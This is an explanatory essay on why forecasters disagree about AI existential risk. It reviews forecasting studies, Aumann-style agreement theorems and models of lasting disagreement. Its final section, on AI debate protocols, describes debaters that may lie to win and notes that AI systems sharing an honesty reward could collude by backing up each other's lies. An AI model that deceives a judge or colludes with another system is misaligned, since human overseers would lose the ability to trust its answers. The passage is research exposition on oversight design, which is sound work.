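Forecasters don't know the answer while they talk, but on short-run questions they soon find out. The Good Judgment Project, the research group that identified the superforecasters, took part in a US intelligence tournament from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. One was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

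The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If an event happened, someone who had given it an 80% chance would score (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and someone who had said 50% would score 0.5. *Compromising improves forecasting* describes how, in the first two years, researchers assigned about 1,600 forecasters to various forms of training, teamwork and tracking, which meant grouping the best performers together. All three improved accuracy. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of the project co-wrote, notes that the forecasters were volunteers from around the world.

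So forecasters can benefit from one another's reasons when none of them knows the answer. But these teams got steady feedback. After a few dozen questions, members could see how reliable each teammate's reasoning had been and weigh it accordingly the next time. People who forecast events in 2100 never get that feedback.

Language models can also exchange reasons before they forecast. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested three models that were then among the best (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 202 questions with known outcomes. In each group, three models forecast each question separately, then were shown one another's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast before and after this exchange by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

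| Group of three models | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Only the second row shows a statistically significant change, an improvement of about 4%, meaning that the typical (geometric mean) probability these groups gave to the true outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Even this is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.017 and a standard correction for running four tests would require one below 0.0125.

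Copies of the same model may gain nothing from discussion because they make the same mistakes, which would be the bias term again. Three rounds of reasoning about the same evidence may also add little to what one round provides. The experiment can't show whether models pool scattered facts better than students do, because the extra information didn't improve the forecasts of the models that received it, even before they saw one another's answers.

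### Beliefs that people already hold

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than guesses about the Eiffel Tower, because most people have no attachment to such a guess, while conspiracy believers have a reputation for resisting evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. People who reported none described some other belief that most experts reject. Each of the 955 participants then had a short exchange with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the belief with facts and evidence.

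Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12%, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points. If we read the ratings as probabilities, the average conspiracy believer went from about 85% to 75%, which roughly halves the odds. In the eight weeks of argument about AI risk, neither group's median odds changed nearly as much.

The researchers told some participants that they would be talking to an AI and others that they would be talking to an expert, but this made no detectable difference. Among those expecting an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner in ways that showed they thought it was a person, and 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts produced the effect, and that a human who could provide the same facts on demand would probably be as effective.

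Everyone in this experiment had a debunking conversation, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers kept only people who started with at least 50% confidence. Some of the drop could therefore be regression toward the mean. An earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a comparison group and found a reduction that lasted at least two months.

More importantly for this question, the AI always argued for the side that experts consider correct. The study shows that a well-informed speaker can move people who hold a firm belief, but not that the truth has an advantage. Testing that would require a matching group of people whom the AI tried to talk into a conspiracy theory. The AI also had favorable conditions, because most conspiracy theories concern past events with an extensive record, and it could draw on facts from that record that the believer had probably never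 heard. The people forecasting AI risk had no comparable facts about 2100 to draw on.

Scientists in adversarial collaborations come closer to the forecasters' situation because both sides know the subject well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars, and only about a third described a clear change of belief. One participant said people "just open" their minds "a little wider." None of the 29 thought the results favored their opponent's view over their own, and five thought their opponent had changed too little given the evidence.

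These scholars had agreed on a method in advance and collected new data, so they met Laughlin and Ellis's first condition better than most people who argue. But their experiments rarely refuted anyone. Often each theory turned out to hold in some circumstances, so a scientist had good reason to refine a view and keep it. Motivated reasoning may also play a part, as the paper acknowledges. The survey relies on people's own accounts of whether they changed their minds, and everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished. Scholars who gave up on a collaboration, or who lost badly, may be missing.

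### AI risk by 2100 and the four conditions

How does the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 compare with the four cards?

The two sides in the eight-week study partly met the first condition, a shared system for finding the answer. They accepted the same definition of the catastrophe and the same rules of probability. But Bayes' rule takes a prior and a likelihood ratio as inputs and doesn't specify how to choose them. The two sides relied on different base rates and had no agreed way to choose between them.

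The question clearly fails the second condition, enough information. Data from the future is missing, and even the outcome might not settle who was right. Suppose that 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The median skeptic had given this a 99.9% chance and the median concerned participant had given it 75%, so the likelihood ratio would favor the skeptic by only 1.33 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the concerned participant by 250 to 1, but there might be no survivors to consider that evidence.

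Estimating AI risk fails the third condition as well. Somebody may hold a well-judged estimate, and the tournament paid participants to be persuasive, but no one can show that 3% is a better number than 0.38% the way one can show that the 7 must be turned over. The fourth condition then fails too, since listeners cannot recognize the right number when they hear it. They have to judge it by who proposed it, how many others agree and whether it fits what they already believe. In such cases, groups that must decide together usually follow the majority. The forecasters didn't have to reach a joint decision, and mostly kept their own estimates.

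This makes the lack of convergence unsurprising, though it doesn't prove that low demonstrability caused it. Most of the experiments with known answers lasted a few minutes or an hour, participants had little at stake, and researchers could choose problems that suited the theory. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* argues that the usual concept of demonstrability is a poor fit for lasting teams whose members have different expertise and whose work has many parts. That description matches the AI forecasters quite well.

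Some parts of their dispute have answers that can be shown to be correct. A forecaster who gives an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050 has made a mistake that anyone can point out. Forecasters can also look up whether an AI system has passed a given test. Levine and Smith describe a card game of Laughlin's in which, similarly, only some claims can be proved. The experimenter has a secret rule, such as "diamonds", and puts down the four of diamonds as an example. Players propose rules and test them with further cards. They can prove that a rule conflicts with the cards so far, but at first "diamonds", "fours" and "red cards" all fit, and groups often choose the rule with the most supporters. As more cards eliminate the wrong rules, the group usually adopts the right one if a player has proposed it.

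Evidence about AI also accumulates, and the resolved questions from 2022 have counted against forecasts of slow progress. But the skeptics and the concerned group already expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in most work by 2100, so another impressive test result fits both of their views, just as another red diamond fits both "diamonds" and "red cards".

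## Mathematical models of agreement and lasting disagreement

The forecasters in the eight-week AI risk study knew one another's estimates and mostly kept their own. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann seems to imply that at least some of them were unreasonable. That conclusion depends on whether they met the theorem's conditions, and in several later models people who reason carefully continue to disagree.

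### Aumann's theorem

A person's posterior is the probability they hold after taking their evidence into account. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

Both conditions are strong. A common prior means that the two people would have agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world before either learned anything, so any later difference comes from what each has learned. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. But neither person has to reveal any evidence, or even say what kind they have.

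The proof starts from the set of all situations compatible with the two people's common knowledge. The first person's evidence divides this set into groups of situations that she can't tell apart. If her posterior of 30% for an event is common knowledge, the event must have a probability of 30% in each group, and therefore over the whole set. If the second person's posterior of 40% were also common knowledge, the same reasoning would give the event a probability of 40% over the same set, which is impossible if the two share a prior.

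### A conversation made of numbers

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior and there are finitely many possibilities, they will eventually agree just by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them.

Suppose that one of four equally likely suspects, Alma, Boris, Carl and Dora, stole a painting. Two investigators, Ines and Raj, want the probability that the thief is a woman, which means Alma or Dora. Alma and Boris work in the north office, and Carl and Dora work in the south office. Ines has found out which office the thief works in, and Raj has found out whether Dora is the thief. Each knows what the other was investigating but not the result. The thief is Alma, so Ines knows that the thief works in the north office, and Raj knows that the thief isn't Dora.

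| Turn | Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines: 1/2 | Nothing, because each office has one woman and one man |
| 2 | Raj: 1/3 | Dora is innocent, or Raj would have said 1 |
| 3 | Ines: 1/2 | The thief works in the north office, or Ines would now know it was Carl and say 0 |
| 4 | Raj: 1/2 | They agree |

Raj changed his mind because Ines repeated her estimate of 1/2. She would have changed it if the thief had worked in the south office, so Raj could rule that office out. Someone who heard only the numbers might have thought she was being stubborn.

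Aumann used a case with this structure to show why the theorem requires common knowledge. Before anyone speaks, Ines can work out that Raj's number is 1/3, and Raj can work out that hers is 1/2. So each knows the other's number, yet the numbers differ. But Raj can't be sure that Ines knows his. As far as he can tell, the thief might be Carl. In that case, Ines would still suspect Dora and wouldn't know whether Raj would say 1/3 or 1.

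Real people rarely have common knowledge in this strict sense, but that does little to explain lasting disagreement. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that if two people come close to common knowledge of their posteriors, those posteriors can differ only by a limited amount.

### How many messages agreement takes

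Perhaps the conversation would simply take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this and proved nearly the opposite. Suppose two people with a common prior want their estimates to differ by no more than ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They need at most

**1 ÷ (δ × ε²) messages**

however much each of them knows. As long as they still disagree by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1, so the process has to stop.

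They need at most 64 messages to agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%. This standard is too loose for AI risk, since the starting medians of 0.1% and 25% in the eight-week study would already meet it. To agree within 5 points with a probability of 90%, they need at most 4,000 messages. For a larger group whose members all hear one another, this maximum grows in proportion to the number of people.

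Doing the calculations is a bigger obstacle than exchanging the messages. Aaronson also describes a procedure for people with limited computing power, but concedes that it isn't practical. Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that is about 64 billion for the 5-point standard. Conversations can also take longer if people say less. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that partners who announce only which action they think is best may exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing, even on problems that require little communication.

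Strangely, the theory also predicts that people who share a prior should, on average, expect each other's next estimate to match their own current one. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, although most people would guess 10% or 15%. If she thought Bob had good reasons to stay lower, she should already have lowered her own number. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, concludes that a disagreement between such people would look like an unbiased random walk, in which nobody could predict who would be higher next.

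The forecasters' disagreement, by contrast, was predictable, since the skeptics could be expected to give lower risk estimates than the concerned group in both week two and week eight. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore be false for these forecasters, most likely the common prior.

### Agreeing before using all the evidence

Even when people agree, they may not have used everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits, which can be retold with coins. Ines and Raj each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Each says 1/2, whatever their own coin shows. They agree at once, and exchanging more estimates won't change their answer, though they would know whether the coins match if they showed them to each other.

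Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the coins landed heads 50.1% of the time, Ines would say 50.1% after heads and 49.9% after tails, and Raj could infer her result from her number. This rarity matters little in practice, because people who round to the nearest percent would say 50% after either result.

People can also give the same probability based on different amounts of evidence. Aumann imagines a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The chance of heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). One toss that lands heads gives 2/3, and so do four tosses with three heads. Suppose Raj has seen a single tail and says 1/3, while Ines says 2/3. Their pooled evidence gives 1/2 if she has seen one toss, but 4/7, or 57%, if she has seen four. Perfect reasoners could work this out by exchanging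 updated probabilities, but ordinary people would do better to ask how many tosses the other has seen.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) proves that people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate that pooling their evidence would give, provided the evidence is substitutable. Evidence is substitutable, roughly, when each person's is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The matching coins are the opposite case, because each is useless alone but the two together are decisive. The guarantee is also loose. According to a formula in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two people would have to run Aaronson's procedure with a tolerance of one billionth to be sure of a mean squared error of at most 0.01 from the pooled estimate.

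Pieces of evidence about AI risk may often need to be combined. A fact about how AI systems acquire goals might matter only together with a fact about whether companies would notice a bad goal. If so, two forecasters who settled on an estimate between their original ones might still have missed what their combined evidence implied.

### Does reason require a common prior?

Aumann attributes the case for common priors to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for assigning different probabilities. Stephen Morris (1995) disputes this in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. Rationality requires people to hold consistent probabilities and revise them properly, but it doesn't determine which probabilities they start with. Economists have a good practical reason to assume a common prior, since someone who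 can choose different priors for everybody can explain almost any behavior, but this doesn't show that reasonable people must share one.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue the opposite. As Aaronson summarizes the argument, suppose someone says that two people's priors differ because they had different teachers. If we go back to before they met those teachers, we see that what looked like a difference in priors was only a difference in experience. If we keep going back, the only differences left may be in their DNA. But how confident should a person be in an opinion if they know that with other genes they would have held the opposite one? Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people who disagree fail to meet the standards of truth-seeking they profess.

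Hanson (2006) made part of this precise in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. He imagines that each person also has a "pre-prior", a probability distribution that covers how people came to have their priors. He then requires that a person's prior for an event E satisfy

**prior(E) = pre-prior(E, given how everyone's priors came about)**

Suppose Ines believes that a random shuffle of genes gave her a high prior for E and Raj a low one, and that the shuffle had nothing to do with whether E is true. Then learning how the shuffle turned out shouldn't change her probability for E, so she can't use the shuffle to justify keeping a high prior. She can keep a different prior from Raj's only if they disagree about where their priors came from.

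So the AI forecasters can usefully argue about where their priors came from. A superforecaster might say that years of scored predictions taught them how slowly the world usually changes, while an AI researcher might say that years of work on AI taught them how quickly it improves. Both are claiming that their prior came from a process that tracks the truth, and others can examine that claim. "Most of my friends think so" would be a much weaker explanation from either side.

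Aaronson isn't persuaded that a common prior is even a useful ideal. He argues that five-year-olds at Sunday school are acquiring priors, not updating a shared distribution over all possible religions. A universal prior would also have to be right for an extraterrestrial, and neither physics nor mathematics seems to single one out. He suggests that having different priors is part of what makes people different people. This may well explain why people disagree, but it doesn't answer Cowen and Hanson's challenge, because a prior can be part of who someone is without being accurate.

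### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers discuss a similar problem without assuming a common prior. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and both have been equally reliable in the past. It seems clear that each should become much less confident in their own answer.

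Christensen (2007) and Elga (2007) defend versions of the equal-weight view, which says you should give a peer's judgment as much weight as your own. It would be odd to conclude that your peer is the one who made the mistake merely because they disagree with you, without some independent reason to think so.

Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that what matters is the evidence and who assessed it correctly. If Ines reasoned well and Raj reasoned badly, she doesn't have to move toward him just because he usually reasons as well as she does. But Raj also thinks he reasoned well, so the advice to stand firm if you are right is hard to follow. The equal-weight view is awkward too, since able philosophers reject it and its supporters therefore seem obliged to give it up at least partly.

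The meaning of equal weight is unclear when two probabilities are very different. The midpoint between 0.1% and 25% is 12.6% in percentage points but 1.8% in log-odds. Moving to 12.6% would require the skeptic to do nearly all the moving in terms of odds. Averaging can also be wrong when people agree. Suppose Ines and Raj both started at 50%, and independent pieces of evidence brought each of them to 80%. Each piece has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas averaging gives 80%.

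Elga himself thinks that the equal-weight view rarely requires people to change their opinions much in messy disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer. The AI forecasters disagreed about many related questions too. Skeptics could also point to their forecasting records, and domain experts to their knowledge of the field. These are reasons to deny that the other side are peers, but they are also convenient for anyone who doesn't want to change their mind. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) observe that disagreement often survives a thorough briefing and joint deliberation, and recommend that people take account of others' opinions anyway when one person's mistake could affect everybody.

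### Calibration in place of a common prior

Recent work in computer science derives agreement without assuming a common prior or perfect reasoning. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a doctor and an AI model see a new patient each day. The doctor notices things that the model can't, and the model has learned from far more patients. They take turns estimating a probability, such as the chance that the patient has a certain disease, until their estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn the truth before the next day begins.

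The main requirement is conversation calibration. Ordinary calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Conversation calibration means that this also holds for each number the other party has just said:

**When a party says *v* in reply to *w*, the average outcome is *v*.**

For example, among all patients for whom the doctor raised the model's estimate from 40% to 70%, 70% should have the disease. If the records show that only 50% do, the doctor's estimates in such cases have been 20 percentage points too far from the model's.

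If both parties meet this requirement over a long enough series, they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, which is the same bound as Aaronson's. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains. Collina, Goel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model meet its half of the requirement. Perfect Bayesians with a correct common prior would meet it automatically, so the older theorem is a special case. *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, gives conditions under which the two parties do as well as the best model in some class of models that can see both sets of evidence. The matching coins example does not meet those conditions.

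This can't avoid the dispute about priors when forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, because calibration is a property of many forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody can say whether a single forecast of 25% is calibrated. If there were a thousand Earths like ours, the concerned group's starting median would imply about 250 catastrophes and the skeptics' about one, and the forecasters could correct themselves after seeing the outcomes on the first few dozen. With only one Earth, they will see a single outcome, and by then it may be too late to correct themselves.

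Practicing on short-run questions about AI would expose some of forecasters' bad habits, but a forecaster can be well calibrated about test scores and still be badly wrong about extinction. The protocols also assume that both parties report their honest predictions, and a debater trying to persuade a judge has no reason to do so.

### Evidence whose meaning is uncertain

People with different priors can still come to agree, given enough evidence. If the median skeptic and the median concerned participant see 20 independent findings, and agree that each is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, their odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of about a million, which takes both above 99.9%. The amount of evidence required depends on their priors. *Learning under Diverse World Views* notes that this kind of convergence isn't uniform, so no fixed amount of evidence is enough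 for every possible prior.

Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* that even unlimited evidence may not be enough if people are unsure what it means. In their model, two people watch an endless series of signals, each of which points toward one hypothesis or another. They don't know how often misleading signals occur. In the long run they learn the exact share of signals, *s*, that points each way, but they still have to judge how probable that share would be under each hypothesis. Their final odds are

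**prior odds × (probability density of *s* if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability density of *s* if it is false)**

The second factor can be small, and it stops growing once people know *s*.

In a hypothetical case, 60% of all tests of AI systems give alarming results. Both sides think this share is only three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, because they suspect that testers would find alarming behavior in safe systems too. The skeptic's estimate of the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the concerned participant's rises from 25% to 50%. Another million tests with the same share of alarming results would change neither estimate. If the two also disagreed about how safe systems behave under testing, their estimates could end up further apart than they began. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in some cases even tiny uncertainty about the signals can cause substantial, lasting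 disagreement.

This model fits very well with one of the eight-week study's main findings, that participants expected even their best short-term question to close little of the gap. They had plenty of signals but no record of past AI catastrophes, or of cases where one did not happen, to show how the signals relate to the outcome.

### The same accident as good news and bad news

Psychologists use "belief polarization" for cases where two people see the same evidence and move further apart. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side, and both groups said they had become more convinced of their original view.

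Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, examine when Bayes' rule allows the same evidence to move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and both people agree on how it does, it must move them in the same direction. But if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, their beliefs can move in opposite directions.

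Here is a case with invented numbers. Suppose the evidence is a major AI accident by 2030, the hypothesis is that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other factor is whether governments learn from accidents. Both people accept these chances of an accident:

| | If a catastrophe is coming | If no catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Governments learn from accidents | 20% | 60% |
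| Governments don't learn from accidents | 60% | 20% |

If governments learn, an early accident frightens them into making rules, so the worlds that avoid catastrophe have often had one. If governments don't learn, an accident is mainly a sign that AI systems are unsafe. The concerned participant thinks there is a 10% chance that governments learn, and the skeptic thinks there is a 90% chance. (To keep the arithmetic simple, each holds this view whether or not a catastrophe is coming.)

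For the concerned participant, the chance of an accident if a catastrophe is coming is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56%. If no catastrophe is coming, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. The likelihood ratio is 56/24, or 2.33. For the skeptic, the two percentages are swapped, so the ratio is 24/56, or 0.43.

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
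| Concerned participant | 25% | 44% |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The concerned participant's odds were 333 times the skeptic's before the accident and are about 1,800 times the skeptic's after it. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more discussion of the accident wouldn't help. They disagree about how governments respond to accidents, so studying the responses to past accidents in aviation or nuclear power would help more.

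The example is plausible, since some panelists in the 2026 survey did expect smaller AI disasters to bring protective rules. The model also fits the forecasters' dispute about base rates, since people who compare AI to different things will interpret many of the same events differently. But the groups in the eight-week study moved slightly closer together, so the model better explains how shared evidence could fail to produce agreement than how their estimates changed.

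### Looking harder for flaws on the other side

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, points out that people examine evidence more closely when it conflicts with their views, as scientists do with anomalous results. A careful search often turns up a real flaw or another explanation, and it is reasonable to give a study less weight after finding a real flaw in it. After many rounds of this, each side has found many more real flaws in the other side's arguments than in its own.

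People who know that they search harder for flaws on one side should expect to find more there, and should allow for it. Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) argues that this correction is difficult because searches produce ambiguous evidence. If you find a flaw, you know there is one, but if you find nothing, you can't tell whether the argument is sound or you missed something.

Suppose that half of the other side's arguments contain a flaw, and that you spot a flaw half the time when there is one. You will then find a flaw in 25% of the arguments. Each of the remaining 75% has a 1/3 chance of containing a flaw you missed. If you know these rates, your average estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed will be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%, which is correct. But if you are unsure how good you are at spotting flaws, you might put the chance of a hidden flaw at 45% when you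 find nothing, which raises your average to 59%. An opponent who examines your side's arguments in the same way will overestimate how often they are flawed, and your views will move further apart.

Dorst argues that such responses can be rational, because people often can't tell exactly how much a failed search should reassure them. A stricter Bayesian would call 45% a mistake that people could correct by checking their searches against arguments with known flaws. That seems right where such checks exist, as in mathematics, but they are much harder to arrange for theories about how future AI will behave.

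This mechanism best fits the forecasters' dispute over long theoretical arguments. It is also compatible with the finding that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, since people have to understand an argument to look for its flaws.

### Listening only to people nearby

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, leave out evidence altogether. Everyone in their model has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, each person adopts the average opinion of everyone, themselves included, who is within a fixed distance ε:

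**new opinion = average of all current opinions within ε of one's own**

Suppose five people start with estimates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 70%, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all estimates within ε of their own, including their own. If ε is 15 points, the person at 0% moves to 5%, the person at 20% moves to 15%, and the person at 10% stays put because the estimates on either side balance. The people at 60% and 70% both move to 65%. In the next round, the first three all reach 10%. After that nobody moves, because the two groups are 55 points apart, which is more than ε. If ε were 100 points, all five would agree on 32% after one round.

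Something like this may have happened among the forecasters. Both groups in the eight-week study considered a change of mind among their own peers highly informative, and superforecasters and experts in the tournament first talked in separate groups. But the formula is a poor description of how people revise small probabilities. A skeptic at 0.1% who averaged with one neighbor at 10% would jump to about 5%, a fiftyfold increase, and nothing in the studies suggests that skeptics behave like that. The model also treats a person's reason for ignoring distant opinions as fixed, when a sensible person might ignore them because the people who hold them have a poor track record. Hegselmann and Krause later added a pull toward the truth for some people, which can bring a whole group to the right answer. That pull would be weak where evidence is scarce, as with extinction by 2100.

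### Motivated reasoning and how to detect it

In all of these models except the last, people can disagree for years without being at fault. A simpler explanation, which Aumann attributes to the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. Karger and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the tournament.

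*First Impressions Matter*, by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag (1999), models confirmation bias mathematically. In the model, a person sometimes misreads a signal that conflicts with their current belief as one that supports it. Suppose 60% of signals point to the truth, and someone who starts with the wrong belief misreads half of those. They correctly read the 40% of signals that favor their belief and misread another 30% as favoring it. Since 70% of the evidence then seems to support them, seeing more of it tends to make them more confident in the wrong belief.

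This explanation is plausible because it doesn't require elaborate differences in background beliefs, and the forecasters had reputations, friendships and in some cases careers tied to their views. Under this explanation, estimates would hardly move, which is also roughly what happens in the models where people reason well.

A transcript of probability estimates can't prove bias. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the beginning of a conversation between two perfect reasoners with a common prior. One person might keep saying 3/4 while the other keeps saying 1/4 and then suddenly agrees. The only exception is an exchange in which someone gives a probability of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't agree at once. The proof invents a set of possibilities and a prior to fit the numbers, so the rational explanation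 of a stubborn exchange may still be implausible.

Better evidence would come from asking people in advance how they would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues have already collected much of the necessary data, because participants said how each possible event by 2030 would change their estimates. If the models of Acemoglu and Jern are right, people should move by about the amount they announced, even if the two sides remain far apart. People who reason toward a favored conclusion should do so when the news suits them and find excuses when it doesn't. A skeptic who fails to move after one alarming event may have learned something reassuring in the meantime, but it would be suspicious if skeptics always received reassuring news alongside alarming events and the concerned group never did. The original study may not supply enough cases for this test, because it had only 22 participants and the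 skeptics gave some of the most informative events about a 1% chance.

A second kind of data would come from long series of forecasts on questions that resolve. A Bayesian's revisions should be unpredictable, so if a forecaster's estimates regularly drift in one direction, the forecaster has been reacting too slowly. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) derived a related test. If someone starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in their estimate, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The test can detect estimates that swing too much. Unwillingness to move is not in itself a sign of bias, because a person who stays at 25% until the answer arrives will pass the test if such events happen 25% of the time.

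Motivated reasoning and the selective scrutiny that Kelly and Dorst describe can both produce predictable drift, so neither kind of data would tell them apart. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to search for flaws in arguments for their own side or for the other side, with equal time and a reward for each flaw that a neutral reviewer confirms. If uneven effort is the problem, people who search their own side's arguments should find about as many flaws in them as their opponents do, and become less confident. If they want to protect their conclusion, they should find fewer flaws, or find just as many without changing their estimate.

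## How debate protocols are designed to reach a correct verdict

Aumann's theorem and the results that followed it describe people who report honest probabilities and end up agreeing. Irving and colleagues designed debate for AI systems that may say anything to win and never have to agree. The hard part is finding rules that lead the judge to the correct verdict.

### Why lying should be a losing strategy

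The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one system's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Each system therefore gains by exposing the other's lies. If the two systems instead shared a reward for honesty, they could earn it by backing up each other's lies, because nobody can measure honesty directly.

Neither system has to defend a falsehood, since each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. This keeps debates short, but the judge has to follow an unnatural rule. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge should rule against Bob even if the moving point still seems convincing.

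The game's central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One reason to accept it is that a lie has to be consistent with everything around it. Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two players see a photograph that the judge can't see, and each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that one spot is its green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there would then be more green above or below it. Bob now needs another lie about those pixels, and Alice can reveal one of them. The honest player usually won in informal play. But even if the assumption holds for photographs, it could fail on questions where a lie has no implications that anyone can check.

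### From a large claim to a single check

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a debate narrows. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen. So Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left for the judge to test.

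```
1–16: seven primes (really six)
├── 1–8: four (correct)
└── 9–16: three (really two)          <- Bob's 1st challenge
    ├── 9–12: one (correct)
    └── 13–16: two (really one)       <- Bob's 2nd challenge
        ├── 13–14: one (correct)
        └── 15–16: one (really none)  <- Bob's 3rd challenge
            ├── 15: prime (false)     <- Bob's 4th challenge
            └── 16: not prime (correct)
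```

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Her counts for the two halves always had to add up to her total, so she could choose where to put the error but couldn't get rid of it. If she had said six and split her counts truthfully, every path would have ended in a true statement, and Bob could not have won. For a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number.

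Bob only has to lead the judge to a claim on which his whole dispute with Alice depends. He never persuades Alice that the answer is six. The forecasters in the eight-week study looked for questions that could settle their dispute in this way, but found none that would close much of the gap. Counting primes is easier because if the total is wrong, at least one part of the count must be wrong. Two forecasters can accept the same list of considerations and still reach different estimates because they weigh them differently. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that the method works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

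### What ideal debate can decide

Computer scientists usually consider a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The judge in Irving and colleagues' theorem is a polynomial-time program, and it can decide harder questions as the debaters get more turns.

| Who speaks | What the judge can decide | Example |
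|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions it can work out alone (the class P) | Is 15 prime? |
| Alice | Questions where a "yes" comes with evidence it can check (NP) | Does this sudoku have a solution? |
| Alice, then Bob | Questions where Alice's answer must survive any single reply | Which vacation destination is best? |
| Both, for a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE | Who wins this turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly? |

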